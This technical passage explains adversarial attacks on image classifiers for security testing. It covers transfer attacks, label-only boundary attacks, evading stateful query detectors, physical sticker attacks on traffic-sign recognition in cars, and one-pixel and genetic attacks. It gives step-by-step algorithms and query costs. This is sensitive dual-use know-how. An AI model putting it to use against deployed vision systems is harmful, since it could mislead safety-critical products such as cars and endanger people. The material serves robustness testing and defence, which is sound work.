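*A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) notes that adversarial examples made on one network can fool another trained on similar data, even if the two have very different structures. The brittle features that Ilyas and colleagues studied are a likely reason. Networks trained on similar images probably learn many of the same brittle features, so the part of a perturbation that reverses those features affects them all. The rest exploits quirks of the surrogate, the network on which the example was made, and has little effect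 on other networks.

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared over 100 transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. They used an L-infinity budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and ran untargeted attacks for ten steps. The surrogate was usually ResNet-50, a convolutional network. In the table, ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and the figures are percentages of images misclassified.

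| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| FGSM, ten small steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| Momentum, four convolutional surrogates | 99.4 | 100.0 (surrogate) | 99.5 (surrogate) | 32.2 | 65.3 |
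| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

Going from one step to ten doubled the success rate on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but lowered it on every other network, because the extra steps fitted the perturbation too closely to ResNet-50. Tuning an attack on the surrogate alone can therefore make it less effective against other networks.

**Momentum** reduces this overfitting by adding up gradients from successive steps:

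```
g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + ∇x L(xt, y) / ‖∇x L(xt, y)‖1
x(t+1) = Π( xt + α · sign( g(t+1) ) )
```

Dividing by the L1 norm puts the gradients on a common scale, and μ sets how much weight the earlier ones keep. If one pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are +3, −1 and +2, then without momentum the pixel moves up, down and up again. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2 and 4, so it moves up each time.

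**Input variation** calculates the gradient on altered copies of the image. The random resizing in the table also pads the image back to its normal size. This favors patterns that work at many alignments over those that work at only one, and such patterns are more likely to work on another network. OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark, accumulates gradients over many random image operations and perturbations. Attacks like this need much more computation per step, and Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend reporting how much they use.

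An attacker can use an **ensemble** of surrogates to look for a change that fools several networks at once. In the benchmark, using four convolutional surrogates raised the attack's success rate on Swin from 28.1% to 65.3%, but ViT remained hard to fool.

Attacks usually transfer better when the surrogate and the target belong to the same family. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, found transfer rates of 91.1–93.4% between vision transformers and 72–82.4% between convolutional networks. Some attacks also transfer well across families. OPS examples crafted on ResNet-50 fooled ViT on 90.6% of images, and LL2S, an attack built for transformers, used ViT as the surrogate and fooled the benchmark's four convolutional networks on 77–91% of images. Replacing a camera's convolutional network with a transformer is therefore a weak defence against transfer attacks.

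In the benchmark, nearly every untargeted attack on an adversarially trained network scored between 40% and 50%, including the ten-step FGSM that transferred badly elsewhere. Much of that 40% is probably ordinary error, because Wang, Ge and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, even if the network also misclassified the original image.

Targeted transfer is much harder. One targeted attack succeeded on 100% of images against the surrogate but only 6.2% against VGG-16 and 0.9% against ViT. The best attack on average, L2T, reached 80.5% and 41.5% after 300 steps. Against the adversarially trained network, all but one of the targeted attacks succeeded on at most 0.3% of images.

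If no suitable network is public, an attacker can train a surrogate on the target's answers, then attack any number of images offline without further queries. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a method that replaces the original training data with synthetic images, which the attacker generates while training the surrogate and labels by querying the target. It worked on MNIST, but at that time nobody had shown that it scaled to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) still lists closely matching training data and heavy computation as requirements for surrogates.

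The record of a transfer test should include the version of the surrogate's weights, because the torchvision library has updated its ResNet weights using stronger training, which makes them more robust. If transfer fails, the surrogate may have been a poor match, so the result is weak evidence of the target's robustness until the tester has tried other surrogates.

### Following the decision boundary with labels alone

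Label-only attacks query the target itself. They start from an image that the network already misclassifies, however odd it looks, and move it towards the original image while keeping the label wrong. The attacker wants the point closest to the original on the decision boundary, where the label changes.

The boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues does this by a random walk:

1. Generate images of random pixels until the network misclassifies one. For a targeted attack, start from any image that the network assigns to the target class.
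2. Take a random step sideways, which leaves the distance to the original unchanged.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again. Keep the new image only if the label is still wrong.
4. Adjust the step sizes. When about half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. If far fewer do, shorten the sideways step.
5. Repeat until the steps towards the original shrink to almost nothing.

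Given enough queries, this simple procedure rivals gradient attacks. On ResNet-50, its median squared change was less than half that of one gradient attack, Carlini and Wagner's, but a third larger than that of another, DeepFool. Brendel and colleagues also used it on two commercial services, one that recognizes brands and one that recognizes celebrities.

The walk is wasteful because it learns almost nothing from rejected steps. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses both kinds of answer to estimate the direction of the boundary. Each round works as follows:

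1. Search between the misclassified image and the original, halving the interval each time, to find a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Query B slightly altered copies of that point, each moved in a random direction u. Record φ = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct.
3. Average the directions, weighted by the answers:

```
direction ≈ 1/(B − 1) · Σb ( φb − mean of φ ) · ub
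```

4. Step in that direction. The first step length tried is the distance to the original divided by the square root of the round number. Halve it until the label is wrong, then start the next round.

B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number, so the fourth round uses 200 queries for the estimate.

The two-pixel classifier from the previous section illustrates one round, with whole-number rounding ignored. Its lead is 3 + 0.5a + 0.25b + ReLU(−b − 4), and the attacker sees only whether the lead is negative. The attacker starts at (−12, −4), a distance of 12.65 from the original.

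| Query | Change (a, b) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway to the original | −6, −2 | wrong |
| Half of that | −3, −1 | correct |
| Between the last two | −4.5, −1.5 | correct |
| Between wrong and correct again | −5.25, −1.75 | wrong |

The last point is 5.53 from the original. For simplicity, the attacker now queries four points around it, one unit away along each axis. Lowering either pixel keeps the label wrong and raising either corrects it, so the estimated direction lowers both pixels equally. The true direction lowers a twice as much as b. The estimate is off by 18 degrees because labels show only which side of the boundary a point is on. A step of 5.53 in the estimated direction leads to about (−9.2, −5.7), which is still misclassified. The attacker then searches back towards the original and finds the boundary at about (−4.6, −2.8). This point is 5.39 from the original, and the smallest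 possible distance is 5.37.

Real images need many more queries. Chen and colleagues measured the median L2 change on ResNet networks, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, boundary attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, boundary attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
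| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

Changing every value by 8 grey levels gives an L2 distance of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph. A thousand queries are therefore enough for a rough untargeted result, while a targeted attack on ImageNet needs closer to 20,000.

Published query counts depend on how small the change to the image has to be. Lee and colleagues give about 20,000–24,000 queries per adversarial example for HopSkipJump and 30,000–35,000 for the boundary attack, while NIST gives under 1,000 for recent black-box methods. At 19 milliseconds a run, 20,000 queries take just over six minutes on the SqueezeNet accelerator. On a web service that charges $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, they cost $20 to $30 for a single image. *ADBA* (2024) reduces the number of queries by comparing two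 directions at the same trial distance. If only one produces a wrong label, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't have to locate the boundary exactly.

Label-only attacks suit an accelerator because they run on the deployed 8-bit network rather than its floating-point original. But HopSkipJump's default settings can fail without warning on a device that accepts only whole grey levels. The attack sets the length of its test moves to the current distance divided by the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image at a distance of 2, that length is 2/3072, which changes each value by about 0.003 of a grey level. Rounding erases nearly all of these changes, so the test images become identical and the estimated direction is meaningless. The tester needs moves long enough to change a good share of the pixels by a whole level.

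### Detecting runs of similar queries

Each of these attacks sends thousands of nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) therefore proposed detecting the series of queries used to make an adversarial example instead of inspecting each image alone. The service stores a compact description of each recent query, compares new queries with the stored ones, and rejects a query or bans the account if the queries are too similar. The paper combined this with a defence against transfer attacks, which do not need such a series of queries.

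In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found that one such defence, Blacklight, stopped every standard attack they tried. They then designed adaptive attacks that took the defence's rejections into account. Against four defences, the best of these attacks raised the success rate from near zero to almost 100%, and the extra queries cost between less than $1 and about $18 per adversarial example. Making Blacklight stricter raised its false alarm rate on unrelated photographs from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

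Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive formal limits on the trade-off between detection and false alarms. The trade-off is especially bad for cameras, because successive frames of the same scene are similar even without an attack. Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight 100 harmless sequences of camera stills in each of two setups, and it flagged all 100 in one and 96 in the other. After tuning, it flagged none of them but caught only 53 and 41 of 100 attacks in the two setups.

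Lee and colleagues' own detector adds a second test. When it finds a run of similar images, it checks whether the class scores are correlated over time, as they are when each query builds on the last. It caught all the attacks and flagged none of the camera sequences. It also withstood an adaptive attack on 20 images from each of two datasets, but this is weak evidence because the same attack never beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in their test. Feng and colleagues had beaten Blacklight on that dataset in 82% and 98% of cases with versions of the same two methods, so Lee and colleagues probably ran a weaker attack or set a stricter standard for success.

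Query detection can make attacks on a web service slower and more expensive, so a tester should measure how it performs against an adaptive attack and on the service's normal traffic. It does little to protect a camera sold to the public, because a buyer can query the camera at home, where no operator is monitoring the queries.

### Patches, posters and road signs

An attacker who alters a physical object can't set pixel values directly. The camera's distance, angle, exposure and focus change the image, so faint noise seldom survives. Physical attacks therefore usually drop the limit on how much each pixel may change and limit the altered area instead. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that covers part of a scene, such as a sticker on a road sign. It can be conspicuous as long as people take it for graffiti or decoration.

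To make the pattern work from many viewpoints, the attacker optimises its average effect, a method known as expectation over transformation:

```
maximise over p:   average over views v of   L( v(x, p), y )
```

Here p is the pattern, x the scene, and v(x, p) the image produced by one random combination of distance, angle and lighting. At each step the program renders the pattern in a batch of random views, averages the gradients, and changes only the pattern's pixels. One attack in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues similarly pastes the image onto a random 3D object and renders it from a random viewpoint, with random lighting and a noisy background. A pattern optimised for distances of 5 to 10 metres may have no effect at 30 metres. An average can also hide a viewpoint where the attack always fails, so the tester should report success by distance and angle.

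*The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patches placed along the edges of traffic signs. The printed signs, photographed from several distances and angles, fooled the network they were designed to attack nearly 80% of the time and still had some effect on other networks. The prints were A4 sheets, much smaller than real signs, and the test used individual photographs instead of a moving car.

Attacks like this may succeed less often in the field. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attacks on four production cars. The attacks used stickers to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, with two surrogate networks for each attack. The cars drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign, and each of the 30 combinations had three runs. Only two combinations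 worked, both against stop signs on the same car, and they succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

One likely cause is the cars' memory. After seeing a sign for one second, three of the four cars still remembered it a minute after it had gone, until they drove past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign on only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. An attack that makes a car recognise a false sign needs only one success, so even with a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, it works on 65% of approaches.

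A later test supports this distinction. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested DiffSign, an attack of the second kind, on commercial systems in production cars. On a sunny afternoon, the testers drove each car past the sign ten times per scenario, with the sign straight ahead or off to the side, and cleared the car's memory between runs. An attack counted as successful if the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. The overall success rate was 97%. Physical attacks can work on real products, but this result doesn't resolve the objection about hidden signs, because memory helps DiffSign and hinders the stickers. Neither test covered rain or darkness.

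A tester of a camera product should therefore test the whole system, including any tracking or memory, and repeat the drive with an unaltered sign as a control. The number of runs also matters, because an attack that fails in three out of three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. Ten successes in ten runs show only that the rate is above 74% under those conditions.

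## Evolving changes to a few pixels

A printed patch lets the attacker change every pixel, but only in one part of the image. The one-pixel attack, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai introduced in 2017, lets the attacker change only one pixel, to any colour. This is an L0 budget of 1. The attacker needs score-based access because the network's class probabilities guide the search.

Gradients don't help much with this problem, because a single pixel usually has to change a lot to matter and there is no gradient between one pixel position and the next. Evolutionary search only compares candidates by fitness, and it creates new ones by mutation, which randomly changes existing candidates. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, list discrete choices and unavailable gradients among the conditions that suit evolutionary search.

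### Differential evolution

The one-pixel attack uses differential evolution, a method from the 1990s that bases its mutations on the differences between existing candidates. Each candidate consists of five numbers, (x, y, R, G, B), which give the pixel's position and its new red, green and blue values. An untargeted attack works as follows:

1. Create 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
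2. Apply each candidate to its own copy of the image and query the network. The fitness is the probability of the correct class, and lower is better.
3. For each candidate, the parent, pick three others at random, a, b and c, and build a child:

```
child = a + F · (b − c)
```

4. Query the network with the child. If its fitness is better than the parent's, it replaces the parent. Otherwise the parent stays.
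5. Repeat from step 3 until the label changes or 100 generations have passed.

For a targeted attack, the fitness is the probability of the target class, and higher is better. The factor F sets the size of the mutation, and the original attack used 0.5. One mutation looks like this:

```
a              = (10, 20, 200, 30, 40)
b − c          = (14, 8, 100, 90, 60) − (6, 12, 60, 50, 20)
               = (8, −4, 40, 40, 40)
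0.5 · (b − c)  = (4, −2, 20, 20, 20)
child          = (14, 18, 220, 50, 60)
```

If the parent lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.62 and the child lowers it to 0.55, the child replaces the parent. Early on, the candidates are scattered, so the differences between them are large and the search covers the whole image. As the candidates gather around promising pixels, the differences shrink and the search automatically becomes finer.

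Published versions of the formula differ in sign, which matters to anyone writing their own implementation. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018) print b + c in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, although their explanation describes a difference. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) print b − c in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*. With a plus sign, the child above would have a red value of 280, and the population would drift towards white pixels in one corner of the image.

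The program also needs a rule for colour values outside the valid range of 0 to 255. Both papers draw the initial colours from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127, which puts nearly a third of the values outside that range. If the program clips them, many candidates start with at least one colour channel fully off or fully on. This probably helps, since extreme colours tend to have the largest effect.

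A 32 × 32 image has 32 × 32 × 256³ possible one-pixel changes, or about 17.2 billion. Differential evolution makes at most about 400 × 100 = 40,000 queries, one for every 430,000 possibilities. But this comparison overstates the method's advantage, because a tester doesn't have to try every colour. Roith and colleagues point out that allowing only the extreme values of each colour channel leaves eight colours per pixel. Trying them all on a 32 × 32 image takes 8,192 queries, about a fifth of the maximum for differential evolution. This search also needs only the top label, though it can miss pixels that work only with an intermediate colour. On a 224 × 224 photograph it would take 401,408 queries, far more than differential evolution.

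The attack suits an 8-bit accelerator because every candidate uses whole grey levels, which avoids the rounding problem that affects HopSkipJump. At 19 milliseconds each, 40,000 queries take almost 13 minutes per image.

### The published success rates

The original paper reported these success rates for untargeted attacks, in percent:

| Test images | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
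|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | 68.7 | 71.7 | 63.5 | |
| CIFAR-10, original version | 22.6 | 35.2 | 31.4 | |
| ImageNet | | | | 16.0 |

The figures in the first row differ between versions of the paper. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an early version, which gave an average of 70.97%. Later sources give 68.36% or 67.97%, depending on whether they list the rate for Network in Network as 72.85% or 71.66%. The table uses the CIFAR-10 figures quoted in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023), which average 67.97% in the first row.

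The choice between these versions matters much less than the drop from the first row to the second. A claim that one pixel fools a network on two thirds of CIFAR-10 images refers to the first row, which was an easier test. Its images, from the competition website Kaggle, are noisier, and the network had already misclassified some of them. The experiment also ran a separate targeted search for each wrong class and counted an image as vulnerable if any search succeeded. The second row is a better guide to the attack's strength because it covers only images that the network classified correctly.

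Trying random pixels and colours also fooled the all-convolutional network on 49.7% of the Kaggle images and Network in Network on 41.7%, but VGG-16 on only 15.6%. Vulnerable pixels therefore seem to be common in the first two networks, while VGG-16 needs a guided search. The paper gives conflicting figures for the number of random tries, so the exact advantage of differential evolution is uncertain.

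Later experiments broadly confirm the lower rates. Roith and colleagues repeated the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and succeeded on 15.4% with AlexNet, 11.1% with VGG-16 and 7.1% with Inception-v3. They allowed 40,000 queries per image for AlexNet but 10,000 for the others, so the three rates aren't directly comparable. Natural evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient from random samples, succeeded on at most 3.1% of images on any of the three networks, which supports the argument that gradients are of little use when an attack changes only a few pixels.

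The attack succeeds less often on ImageNet partly because one pixel is only about 1/50,000 of an ImageNet photograph, compared with 1/1,024 of a CIFAR-10 image, so it contributes far less to each score. The search also covers less of the image, because 40,000 queries are too few to try every position even once. The pixel's smaller contribution probably matters more. Half of the successful searches on AlexNet took 785 queries or fewer, which suggests that the search finds most usable pixels early. Zhao and colleagues allowed about 80,000 queries with a modified attack, but it succeeded on only 11.7% of images for AlexNet and 10.7% for ResNet-50.

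The wrong labels on ImageNet also come with low confidence. AlexNet gave its new label an average probability of 22.9%, which was enough to rank first among 1,000 classes. This is partly because the untargeted fitness function only rewards lowering the correct class's probability. The network may also have been unsure to begin with. In one two-pixel example from Roith and colleagues, the label changed from "cup", at 27.1%, to "consommé", at 37.3%. An operator who discards labels below 50% would stop such attacks but would also discard the original "cup". A tester should therefore record the confidence before and after the change.

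### How one pixel affects the last layer

Vargas and Su (2020), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced the change through a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They ran the original and altered images through the network and compared the outputs of each convolutional layer. At every position, their propagation map shows the largest difference found in any filter:

```
map(layer) = max over filters k of  | output(k, original) − output(k, altered) |
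```

In a typical successful attack, the difference started as a small spot and grew until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. Some spread is inevitable because, with 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a single input pixel affects a 3 × 3 square in the first layer and a 5 × 5 square in the second. After 16 layers the square is 33 pixels wide, so a pixel near the centre of a CIFAR-10 image can reach everywhere. The maps are useful for showing the strength of the effect, which in places came close to the largest value in the original layer.

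However, a strong effect in the last layer doesn't guarantee a wrong label. In one failed attack the difference faded almost completely, but in two others it spread strongly. One of these spread at least as strongly as the successful attack and lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 52%, while the other lowered it only from 100% to 99%. Averaged over many images, successful and failed attacks looked much the same. Propagation maps can therefore show where a change spreads, but they can't predict whether it will alter the label.

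In the same study, Vargas and Su tested how much position matters by applying each successful change to a different pixel. At a random position, the change fooled ResNet on 3.1% of these images and LeNet, a small early network, on 4.9%. At one of the eight neighbouring pixels, the rates were 31.3% and 33.1%. They concluded that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the patches of the image that feed each output, rather than in individual pixels. This is plausible because neighbouring pixels fall within mostly the same filter windows during convolution. However, results from two networks are weak evidence for a general rule.

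### Five less visible pixels

A single changed pixel is often easy to see, because the attack puts no limit on its colour. In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, the average change was between 123 and 145 grey levels per colour channel. Su and colleagues therefore tried changing five pixels by smaller amounts. Each candidate has 25 numbers, and its fitness includes a penalty for visibility:

```
fitness = 0.25 · P(correct class) + 0.75 · (R + G + B) / 256
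```

Here R, G and B are the average changes to the three colour channels, and lower fitness is better. The weights strongly favour faint changes. Reducing the change by 20 levels in every channel improves the fitness by 0.75 × 60/256, or about 0.18. The attack would have to lower the probability of the correct class by 70 percentage points to gain as much from the first term. Su and colleagues chose these weights because a larger weight on the probability made the changes much more visible.

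They compared two values of F on 500 images for each CIFAR-10 network and 250 for AlexNet. The table gives the success rate and the average change per channel, in grey levels.

| Network | Success, F = 0.5 | Change, F = 0.5 | Success, F = 0.1 | Change, F = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 72.3% | 24.6 | 71.9% | 20.4 |
| Network in Network | 78.2% | 19.0 | 77.6% | 14.8 |
| VGG-16 | 61.3% | 24.6 | 56.5% | 23.0 |
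| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 26.7% | 6.2 | 31.9% | 2.4 |

The paper's abstract combines the CIFAR-10 success rates for F = 0.5 with the smaller changes for F = 0.1, so no single setting achieved both. The difference is small, but comparisons with other attacks should use results from one setting.

Su and colleagues also tested crossover, which copies some of the parent's numbers into the child. They tried exchanging positions, colours or both, and success on the all-convolutional network stayed between 70.9% and 72.3%. With 500 images the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the differences are too small to show which variant is best, but the results suggest that crossover isn't worth adding. They argue that a vulnerable pixel needs a particular colour, so separating position from colour makes a successful candidate less effective.

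The AlexNet result needs more caution. Changing five pixels by an average of 2.4 levels per channel barely alters a 227 × 227 photograph, yet it supposedly changed the label on almost a third of the images. Many of those images were probably close to another class already. The average confidence in the new label was only 14.9%, but uniform probabilities over 1,000 classes would be 0.1% each. Some classes were therefore still clearly more probable than others, although Su and colleagues describe the low confidence as a sign of nearly uniform probabilities.

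### Mapping all the vulnerable pixels

Ordinary differential evolution tends to end with a population of near-copies, because nothing stops every candidate from moving to the same good pixel. That is fine for finding one adversarial example but no use for finding out how much of an image is vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues solve this with fitness sharing, which divides a candidate's fitness by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

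```
shared fitness = fitness / Σ sh(d)
sh(d) = 1 − d/r  if d < r,  otherwise 0
```

Here d is the distance from a candidate to each member of the population, including itself at distance 0, and r is the sharing radius, 4 pixels for CIFAR-10. In this version, higher fitness is better. A candidate with a fitness of 0.9 and two neighbours, each one pixel away, has a sum of 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.5 and a shared fitness of 0.9 / 2.5 = 0.36. An isolated candidate with a fitness of 0.6 keeps that value and ranks higher. The algorithm pools parents and children, keeps the better half by shared fitness, and always retains the candidate with the best unshared fitness.

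On ResNet-18, ten runs of the original attack on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images found an average of 1.3 vulnerable pixels per vulnerable image. One run with sharing found an average of 37.3 in about a ninth of the time. Sharing hardly changed the attack's success rate, as 28.4% of images were vulnerable with it and 27.2% without it.

Many of the vulnerable pixels lay outside the object. After separating objects from backgrounds, partly by hand, Zhao and colleagues found vulnerable background pixels in 61–67% of the vulnerable images, depending on the network. Planes, birds and ships had especially many. Background changes often made the networks classify ships as planes, but the reverse was less common. Sky appeared in 81% of a sample of plane photographs from the training set, so the networks may have learned to associate sky with planes. If so, more varied backgrounds in the training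 data might help.

The vulnerable pixels differed from network to network. Only 9.8% of the images were vulnerable on all three CIFAR-10 networks, and just 1.2% of the vulnerable pixels were common to all three. A one-pixel example made on a surrogate is therefore unlikely to fool a different network.

Targeted attacks succeeded far less often, in 5.0% of attempts on ResNet-18 and 13.2% on VGG-16, with each attempt at a particular wrong class counted separately. On ImageNet, thousands of attempts produced four successes on AlexNet and fourteen on ResNet-50, all between closely related classes such as two breeds of dog.

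Adversarial training helped, even though it used L-infinity attacks, which change any single pixel far less than a one-pixel attack does. The success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 28.4% to 14.0% with PGD training and 9.7% with TRADES, a variant that balances robustness against accuracy on normal images. Under TRADES, the vulnerable pixels lowered confidence in the correct class by an average of less than 8 percentage points. Such a small drop changes the label only if another class was already close, so most of the remaining successes were on borderline images.

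### Visibility, filtering and diagnostic value

On correctly classified images, the one-pixel attack fails more often than it succeeds against most of the networks above, and on ImageNet the errors it causes have low confidence. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which covers 32 studies, therefore overstates the attack when it describes single-pixel changes as a reliable way to cause high-confidence errors. The review itself finds that the field relies too much on toy benchmarks and measures success inconsistently.

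A pixel that differs sharply from its surroundings is also easy to remove. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. If the values are 90, 92, 95, 91, 220, 94, 93, 96 and 90, the median of 93 replaces the outlier of 220. An adaptive attacker who includes the filter in the search gains little by changing one pixel, because that can move the median only to an adjacent value in the sorted list. But changing five pixels in the same neighbourhood can set the median to any value, so the filter is no defence against a small patch. Filtering also adds processing time and blurs fine detail, so the tester should measure its effect on normal accuracy.

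A realistic attacker is unlikely to be limited to one pixel. Anyone who can edit the image file can usually edit more of it, and Su and colleagues concede that situations allowing one changed pixel but not five are uncommon. An attacker in front of a camera can't control individual pixels. The attacks in the previous two sections are more relevant for a security test.

The one-pixel attack is more useful as a diagnostic. When a gradient attack changes thousands of values, it is hard to tell which ones caused the error, but a one-pixel change has an exact position and colour. A map of vulnerable pixels can reveal that a network relies on the sky behind a plane, which an overall accuracy figure would not show. The test can also help assess accidental faults, such as a sensor pixel stuck at one colour. For these faults, the random-position results are more realistic than the attack's success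 rate. About a third of the images in the ResNet experiment were vulnerable, and moving the successful change to a random pixel worked on 3.1% of those, or about 1% of all the images tested.

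## Evolving changes to the whole image

An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel a little, so each candidate holds thousands of numbers instead of five. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and a 299 × 299 image for Inception-v3 has about 268,000. Randomly mutating that many values seldom helps much, so these attacks differ mainly in how they shrink or guide the search. Like the one-pixel attack, they need score-based access.

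### GenAttack step by step

The best-known of these attacks is a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search that usually makes each child by mixing two parents. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, designed it for targeted attacks:

1. Create N images by adding random noise between −ε and +ε to every value of the original.
2. Query the network with each image and calculate its fitness:

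```
fitness = log P(target class) − log( sum of P over all other classes )
```

3. If the fittest image already gets the target label, stop. Otherwise copy it unchanged into the next generation.
4. Convert the fitness values to selection probabilities with softmax, and draw two parents for each remaining place.
5. Build each child by taking every value from one parent or the other at random (crossover).
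6. Mutate the child by adding noise between −αε and +αε to each value with probability ρ.
7. Clip any change larger than ε, and return to step 2.

Suppose three candidates give the target class probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. Their fitness values are −2.20, −2.94 and −3.89, and softmax selects them with probabilities of 60%, 29% and 11%. Dividing the fitness values by a temperature of 0.5 before applying softmax would raise the best candidate's selection probability to about 80%. The search would then exploit that candidate faster but lose variety sooner.

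Implemented as printed, the crossover rule favours the less fit parent for most of the search. It takes a value from parent 1 with probability fitness₁ / (fitness₁ + fitness₂), but fitness is negative whenever the target class has a probability below one half. When both parents have negative fitness, the less fit one has the larger magnitude and so supplies more of the child's values. For the first and third candidates above, the fitter parent supplies only 2.20 / 6.09, or 36%, of the values. Using the selection probabilities instead raises its share to 84%.

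Alzantot and colleagues used a population of only six, because every member costs a query in each generation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they fixed ρ at 0.05 and α at 1. For ImageNet they made both rates fall when the search stalled:

```
ρ = max( 0.10, 0.5 × 0.9^k )
α = max( 0.15, 0.4 × 0.9^k )
```

The counter k goes up by one whenever 100 generations in a row fail to improve the best candidate. Early mutations are therefore large and frequent, and later ones make finer adjustments. The rate ρ reaches its minimum after 16 such stalls, or about 9,600 queries.

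The other change for ImageNet was to evolve the noise on a coarse grid 96 cells wide and enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image. Each evolved number then shifts several neighbouring pixels together, and the search has about a tenth as many numbers to set. With both changes, the median number of queries on Inception-v3 fell from 97,493 to 11,081.

### The comparison with ZOO

Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO (zeroth order optimization), an earlier score-based attack that estimates the gradient one value at a time. ZOO moves a single pixel value slightly up, then slightly down, and divides the difference in the loss by the distance between the two values. A full gradient for Inception-v3 would take 536,406 queries, so ZOO updates randomly chosen values instead.

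| Network | ZOO success | ZOO median queries | GenAttack success | GenAttack median queries | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 2,118,222 | 100% | 996 | 2,126 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 | 96.5% | 804 | 2,568 times |
| Inception-v3 | 18% | 2,611,456 | 100% | 11,081 | 237 times |

These savings are now mainly of historical interest. The medians for Inception-v3 give a ratio of 236, not 237. The medians cover only successful runs, and ZOO succeeded on fewer than one image in five against Inception-v3. ZOO also searches for the smallest possible change, which is harder than finding any change within a fixed limit.

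A fairer comparison is with an attack from the same year that estimates the whole gradient from random samples. That attack needed a median of 14,737 queries on Inception-v3 with the same L-infinity budget, and GenAttack needed 25% fewer. Most of the improvement over ZOO therefore came from changing many pixels at once, which doesn't require evolution.

GenAttack had a clearer advantage when the network's input passed through a step that hides gradients. One such defence rounds pixel values to fewer bits, which erases the tiny pixel changes ZOO relies on. Despite this rounding, GenAttack succeeded on 95% of ImageNet images and ZOO on 8%. An accelerator with 8-bit inputs poses a milder version of the same problem. Against a defence that randomly drops and reconstructs pixels, Alzantot and colleagues averaged each candidate's fitness over 32 queries. With a budget three times as large, they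 succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images, using a median of about 188,000 queries. That defence also cut the network's normal accuracy from 80% to 40%.

A separate attack with the same name worked on commercial services. *When George Clooney Is Not George Clooney* describes a genetic algorithm that repeatedly adds noise to photographs of celebrities. The attack had a success rate of 86.6% against Amazon's celebrity recognition service and 100% against that of Naver, a Korean internet company. The attackers needed neither a GPU nor the networks' weights.

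### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy keeps a probability distribution over candidates instead of a fixed set of parents. In each round it draws samples from the distribution, evaluates them, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. Natural evolution strategies (NES), in the form used for attacks, draw samples from a round cloud centred on the current image x:

```
g = 1/(n·σ) · Σi F(x + σ·ui) · ui
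```

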